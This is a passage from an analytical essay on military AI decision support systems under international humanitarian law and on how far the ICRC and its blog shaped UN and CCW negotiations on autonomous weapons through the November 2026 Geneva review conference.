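An attack can also harm people far from where the bomb falls. In *Deciding under algorithms* (March 2026), the independent legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Destroying it may stop the water pumps and cut power to the hospital. Proportionality requires commanders to consider such effects if they can foresee them, but without good tools they can often predict little more than a likely blackout.

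An AI decision support system could model a power grid, simulate several kinds of damage, and estimate how long the outage would last and which hospitals would lose power. Geairon argues that the law stays the same, but commanders have to meet a higher standard of care because they can foresee more. A commander could hardly claim that a hospital's loss of power was unforeseeable if the system had predicted it.

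Geairon warns of what she calls an illusion of precision. Databases often leave out improvised repairs and the informal routes by which aid reaches people. They also record slow harm poorly. When a strike closes a school, children lose their education and the neighbourhood may lose a shelter, but neither loss is easy to score. An officer may therefore overlook serious harm without having decided to accept it. Geairon asks armed forces to record how they interpreted and weighed the software's output, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision.

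She argues for the benefits mostly by pointing to energy companies and disaster planners, who already use similar models. She acknowledges that there is little public information about the military versions. The comparison is reasonable for the physics of a power grid, but a utility company knows its own network and nobody is trying to deceive it.

### Can a company build a lawful system?

Somebody has to choose the score at which a system flags a person. If a company lowers that score, the system will catch more fighters, but it will also flag more civilians for a tired officer to review.

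States increasingly want military AI to be "lawful by design", with developers considering IHL from the start. Bruun and Goussac support the aim in their May 2026 post but point out that nobody has settled what the phrase means. It could mean writing legal rules into the software, reviewing its legality during development or holding companies to a common standard.

Bruun and Goussac ask states to keep three limits in mind. Many suppliers, particularly small start-ups, may lack the expertise to turn IHL into technical requirements. Good design also cannot guarantee lawful use, because an army may use a system in surroundings it was not designed for, or give it to people who do not understand it. And IHL primarily binds states, so a government cannot pass its duty on to a supplier. Bruun and Goussac therefore want states to be able to test suppliers' claims independently and to write disclosure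 duties into contracts.

This is sensible, though it may be hard to enforce against a company whose product an army already depends on. Schwarz is more suspicious of the companies' motives. She writes that investors have put some $130 billion of venture capital into military technology start-ups since 2021, and that they expect quick returns from an industry used to releasing a product and fixing it later. Frequent updates make this worse, since each substantial one may break something that passed an earlier test.

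### Could these tools save civilians?

The series also includes an argument for using such systems. Harper notes that people can hold far less information in their heads than a computer can. A system that combined detailed knowledge of the battlefield with all the rules and case law of IHL might allow more precise judgements about targets and proportionality. She says AI could help armies that define success as better compliance with the law, but the risks grow if they only want faster decisions.

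Zhou and Greipl give more practical examples, such as software that could search public sources for signs of civilians near a target or suggest the weapon that would harm the fewest people. They also want armies to build tools whose main purpose is to protect civilians, for instance by recognising the red cross on a hospital roof or mapping which homes depend on which pumping station. They found that hardly anyone was investing in such tools. They add that an AI DSS cannot repair an unlawful targeting policy. If an army's rules treat every man of fighting age as a target, better software will only help the army find more of these men.

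Outside the blog, the American research organisation CNA offers the broadest evidence for this side. Its analysts examined more than 2,000 instances of civilian harm and identified 12 ways it came about. According to CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, AI could help to reduce all 12 at least partly. This is a good reason to build and test such tools, but CNA estimated what AI could do about past mistakes and did not measure what happened when armies used it.

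The critics lack that measurement too. They have solid evidence that people trust machines too much and that training data can be skewed, but most of that evidence comes from hospitals, civilian software and older weapons. Schwarz observes that civilians have not received the promised protection and that violence is rising sharply in wars where armies use AI. Those facts weaken the more confident promises, but they do not show that the software caused the deaths, since governments also decide how many civilian deaths they will accept.

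Armies hold most of the data that could settle the question and rarely publish them. Given the blog's rule on denouncing parties to a conflict, detailed cases are easier to find in academic work. Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* lists among its subjects Lavender and The Gospel, two systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. For now, the evidence better supports using AI to find civilians than using it to find people to kill. An army that wrongly believes a civilian is present usually loses time or an opportunity, but one that mistakes a civilian for a fighter can kill an innocent person.

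### What the ICRC officially asks for

The ICRC's own requests closely resemble those of Zhou and Greipl. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, contains 16 preliminary recommendations on AI DSS. The main ones follow the life of a system:

- Before adopting it, armed forces should ask whether they need AI for the task at all, and states must include it in legal reviews where it forms part of a weapon or of how forces use one.
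- Developers should use data that represent the civilians in the area, reduce bias, let users challenge the output, and test the system again whenever someone changes it or puts it to a new use.
- Users must never treat its output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and need to check it against all other information reasonably available.
- Commanders should consider slowing down on purpose at certain points, a practice that soldiers call tactical patience.
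- After using it, armed forces should examine what it did to civilians and how people responded to it, and be able to suspend it until they have fixed any problem.

The recommendations also cover detention, where AI may inform decisions about whom to hold and for how long. The ICRC wants guards and officials to stay in direct contact with detainees.

The ICRC wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), with two bans and strict limits, but it does not ask for a treaty on decision support. For decision support, it starts from existing IHL and says that states may reinforce that law with further legal instruments, operational guidance or policy, depending on the use. Some of its recommendations use the word "must", but the document itself is not legally binding.

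Bruun and Bo give a good reason to treat the two technologies differently. A mistake by an AWS harms people directly, while a mistake by an AI DSS does so only if somebody acts on its advice. The term AI DSS also covers everything from fuel deliveries to lists of people to kill, so a general ban would make little sense. SIPRI (2025) compared the two technologies' risks, legal aspects and policy responses because decision support was attracting more attention and states had to work out where it fitted into their discussions.

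When human review is cursory, there is little difference between an AI decision support system and an autonomous weapon. The ICRC says that decision support systems must not feed target profiles or recommendations directly into autonomous weapons that target people, but this doesn't address cursory review. The ICRC would ban a drone that selects a man and kills him without further human intervention, but if an officer approves the same man's death after a few seconds in front of a screen, only existing law and good practice constrain that decision. Existing law requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target, but an outsider would find it very hard to prove that he did not.

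## How much have the ICRC and its blog influenced the UN debate?

The ICRC has helped shape how states talk about autonomous weapon systems (AWS), but it has not persuaded the states that can block a treaty to accept the boldest parts of its proposal. There is evidence that people who follow the talks read the blog, but none that it has changed any state's position.

### Two places to make rules

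The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980, and states add protocols to it on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. They have discussed AWS in Geneva since 2014, mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The advantage of consensus is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all take part. A treaty they accepted would bind many of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

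In the UN General Assembly in New York, every member state has one vote and none has a veto. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on them in December. These resolutions are not binding. The Assembly can also start treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

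Supporters of new law disagree about where to negotiate it. In its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the British campaign group Article 36 urged states to choose a forum "where progress cannot be blocked" and pointed to the General Assembly. South Africa also wants negotiations, but in September 2026 it warned against moving them out of the CCW, because splitting the talks could deepen divisions between states.

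### From a proposal to a missed deadline

The first big test of the ICRC's May 2021 position came within seven months, at a CCW review conference, which is held about every five years. The parties extended the experts' talks but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on world leaders to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and to finish by 2026. In their *Joint call by the UN Secretary General*, they argued that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply to these weapons.

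A month later the CCW parties gave the GGE a more modest task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration. The GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put the elements into a draft known as the rolling text, which he revised as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days on this task between 2024 and 2026.

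The General Assembly passed a resolution on AWS by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and another by 164 to 6 in December 2025. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour in the First Committee, compared with 156 at the same stage a year earlier. Voting yes did not mean endorsing the ICRC's two bans. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups, states used the 2025 draft resolution to ask the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". This returned the question to the CCW, where one state can block it.

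A better measure of support is the number of states that said they would negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign, counts 46 by the end of 2025, most of them through a joint statement that Brazil read out. Another 26 joined in March 2026, when the African Group also spoke in favour, and four more at the GGE's last session. Of these 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

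Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, six days before that last session. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". By then, 72 of the 76 states had already declared their position, so the appeal may have encouraged them but came too late to explain why the group had grown.

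### What states took from the ICRC's proposal

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, shows how much of the ICRC's proposal had entered the draft before the last rounds of bargaining. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, the CCW's term.)

| The ICRC's request | Rolling text of December 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define an AWS as a weapon that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention | A system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks | Taken up |
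| Ban unpredictable AWS | A ban on using AWS if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires | Largely taken up |
| Ban anti-personnel AWS | Only a ban on attacking civilians, which IHL already contains | Left out |
| Allow only targets that are military by nature | States should restrict use to "military objects" | Weakened, then dropped by July 2026 |
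| Limit duration, area and number of strikes | States should limit these so that users can anticipate and control the effects | Taken up, but only as a "should" |
| Allow use only where there are no civilians | States should keep AWS within a defined perimeter to make civilian harm less likely | Weakened |
| Keep a person able to supervise and switch off the weapon | States should ensure timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | Weakened |

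In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC took the phrase "military objects" to mean only objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks. But the phrase is loose enough that a government could argue it also covers a hotel full of soldiers, which the ICRC wants to exclude.

The GGE mostly accepted the ICRC's requests that spell out existing law, such as the ban on unpredictable weapons. It resisted those that would add to the law, such as a ban on using AWS to target people, or a rule against using them on targets that an army could lawfully attack with another weapon.

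The text was weakened further before the GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In August, the ICRC had asked states to keep the detail on how people should exercise judgement and control. At a preparatory meeting the week after the report was adopted, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the speeches.

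France listed several missing elements, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Under the December rolling text, states were to prevent significant changes of this kind without human intervention, including changes through machine learning during use. That was one of the few practical rules that would have supported the ban on unpredictable weapons. Panama said the ethical considerations and some of the guidance on applying human control were also missing.

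The ICRC still made two gains from the process. After years of arguing about what an autonomous weapon was, states agreed on a description that did not depend on whether the weapon used AI. They also agreed that human judgement and control were needed to comply with the law. The United States praised both results, which suggests that neither would greatly restrict its plans.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

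The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

The speeches at the September meeting show why governments disagreed:

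- Russia saw no convincing case for new bans or restrictions. It said that IHL already applies in full, that AWS could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to keep human control.
- The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies to AWS and when states should review a modified weapon. It asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings and specialist subgroups, and for states to share their practices voluntarily.
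- European states wanted different things. Austria called for a negotiating mandate at once and said that another round of discussion would settle nothing. France was open to negotiations but would accept less for the sake of consensus. Switzerland aimed for a binding instrument but could live with a mixture of legal and political commitments. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate with broad support and stopped short of asking for a treaty.
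- Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that dealt with AWS. His stated aim was to run its work impartially and consult all sides.

The American request is reasonable because the legal questions are hard, but granting it would also let the United States keep developing the weapons for years without deciding whether to accept binding limits.

To apply pressure, Panama said states should cut the discussions to five days if they only wanted to repeat old ones. It also suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties ready to negotiate would be enough to call one, though they would probably still need consensus to adopt the protocol.

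The conference gave the GGE two years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Switzerland had a stake in a good result because its ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over the conference. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

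The ICRC was right to regret that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. The GGE must now draft an instrument, whereas before it had to draft only the elements of one. But Guterres and Spoljaric had asked for a finished treaty by 2026, and states have not agreed that the instrument will be a treaty.

Spoljaric raised the matter at the UN Security Council three days after the conference closed. The ICRC (2026) published her statement under a title rejecting any weapon or way of fighting that would take war "beyond the limits of human control". Her audience included the United States and Russia, which have a veto there too.

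### How much of this was the ICRC's doing?

Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. The GGE's description of autonomous weapon systems is close to the ICRC's definition, but the US Department of Defense used almost the same words in a 2012 directive. In 2019, two years before the ICRC announced its position, Article 36 published papers on target profiles and on weapons that target people.

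The ICRC has also adopted phrases from states. In September 2025 Brazil and 41 other countries called the rolling text a "sufficient basis" for negotiations. In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC called the later draft a "strong and sufficient basis", even though that draft lacked the ban on targeting people. The ICRC probably preferred an imperfect draft to another decade of talks.

The ICRC also supports a "two-tier" approach of banning some AWS and regulating the rest. France said the GGE's final report confirmed this approach. The ICRC's 2021 position surely helped to spread it, but many governments and campaigners promoted it too, and nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

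The limit to targets that are military by nature is a better test of the ICRC's influence, because it is a technical idea few people outside the ICRC's legal circle would think of first. If the ICRC put it into the rolling text, then the ICRC influenced the drafting, even though the limit was later dropped.

States do cite the ICRC by name. In September 2026 Austria said it heeded the renewed appeal, and Panama asked for a protocol in line with it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also repeated the appeal in a video message, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session, though she works for one of the two people who issued it. These statements show that diplomats find the ICRC's authority useful. But Austria and Panama were already among seven countries leading the push for a treaty within a year, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's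 *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). It would be stronger evidence of influence if a reluctant government had changed its position and credited the ICRC.

The ICRC's role in an earlier weapons ban is another reason to take it seriously. Between 1989 and 1991 it brought experts together to study lasers designed to blind soldiers, and their findings helped Sweden and other states argue for the ban that the CCW parties adopted in 1995. So a forum that works by consensus can ban a weapon before armies use it widely. However, few armies depended on blinding lasers, and the United States had turned against them a few weeks before the ban.

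Landmines were harder to ban. The ICRC called for complete prohibition in 1994, and its surgeons could describe the mine injuries they had treated, but in 1996 the CCW parties agreed only to tighter restrictions. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and they concluded a ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. The ICRC had made the humanitarian case, but Canada started these negotiations, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize, organised much of the public pressure.

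With AWS, the ICRC is in a weaker position than in either of those cases. Major armies want these weapons, and its surgeons cannot yet cite large numbers of victims. It has again supplied legal arguments and moral authority, while Brazil, Austria and others have gathered the votes and Stop Killer Robots has kept up the pressure since 2013. The ICRC probably made the draft more precise and the case for a treaty more respectable. It has not changed the calculations of Russia or the United States, either of which can block a treaty under the CCW's rules.

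### Did anybody act on the blog?

The editors have tried to time posts to reach diplomats. They published the posts by Schwarz and Ekelhof on human control in August 2018, the month of a GGE session. In 2024 Laura Bruun wrote on the blog about what the AWS talks could learn from earlier arms control.

The clearest recent example is from October 2026. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's legal unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, delivered the ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) on 14 October. The next morning, the ICRC Humanitarian Law &amp; Policy Blog published Droege's post calling on states to make rules on autonomous weapons. Delegates could read the post while the committee was meeting, but it may not have won any votes, since 156 states had already backed a similar resolution the year before.

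Some ideas in the GGE's text resemble ideas on the blog, but they may have come from elsewhere. The rolling text of December 2025 included a call for states to reduce both automation bias and bias in data. Researchers were studying automation bias long before the blog existed. Ekelhof had argued in 2018 that control is spread across a military organisation, and Italy said that under the final report people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Armed forces already knew from their own practice how they plan an attack.

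The debate about dignity, the subject of some of the blog's best posts, seems to have had even less effect. The December text at least mentioned "due regard for ethical considerations", but Panama's complaint suggests that little or none of this was left by September.

A citation in a UN paper would show that a diplomat had read a post, or at least found it useful. Showing that the post had an effect would require more, such as a delegation that changed its proposal and named the post as a reason. The blog may still influence officials slowly, by giving a young government lawyer an argument that she uses years later. This is plausible given the blog's intended readers, but very hard to demonstrate.

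The blog's recent series is also mostly about software that advises people, which the GGE's text does not cover. States discussed military AI more broadly in separate UN exchanges in June 2026. The series is more likely to influence governments in discussions like these than in the GGE.
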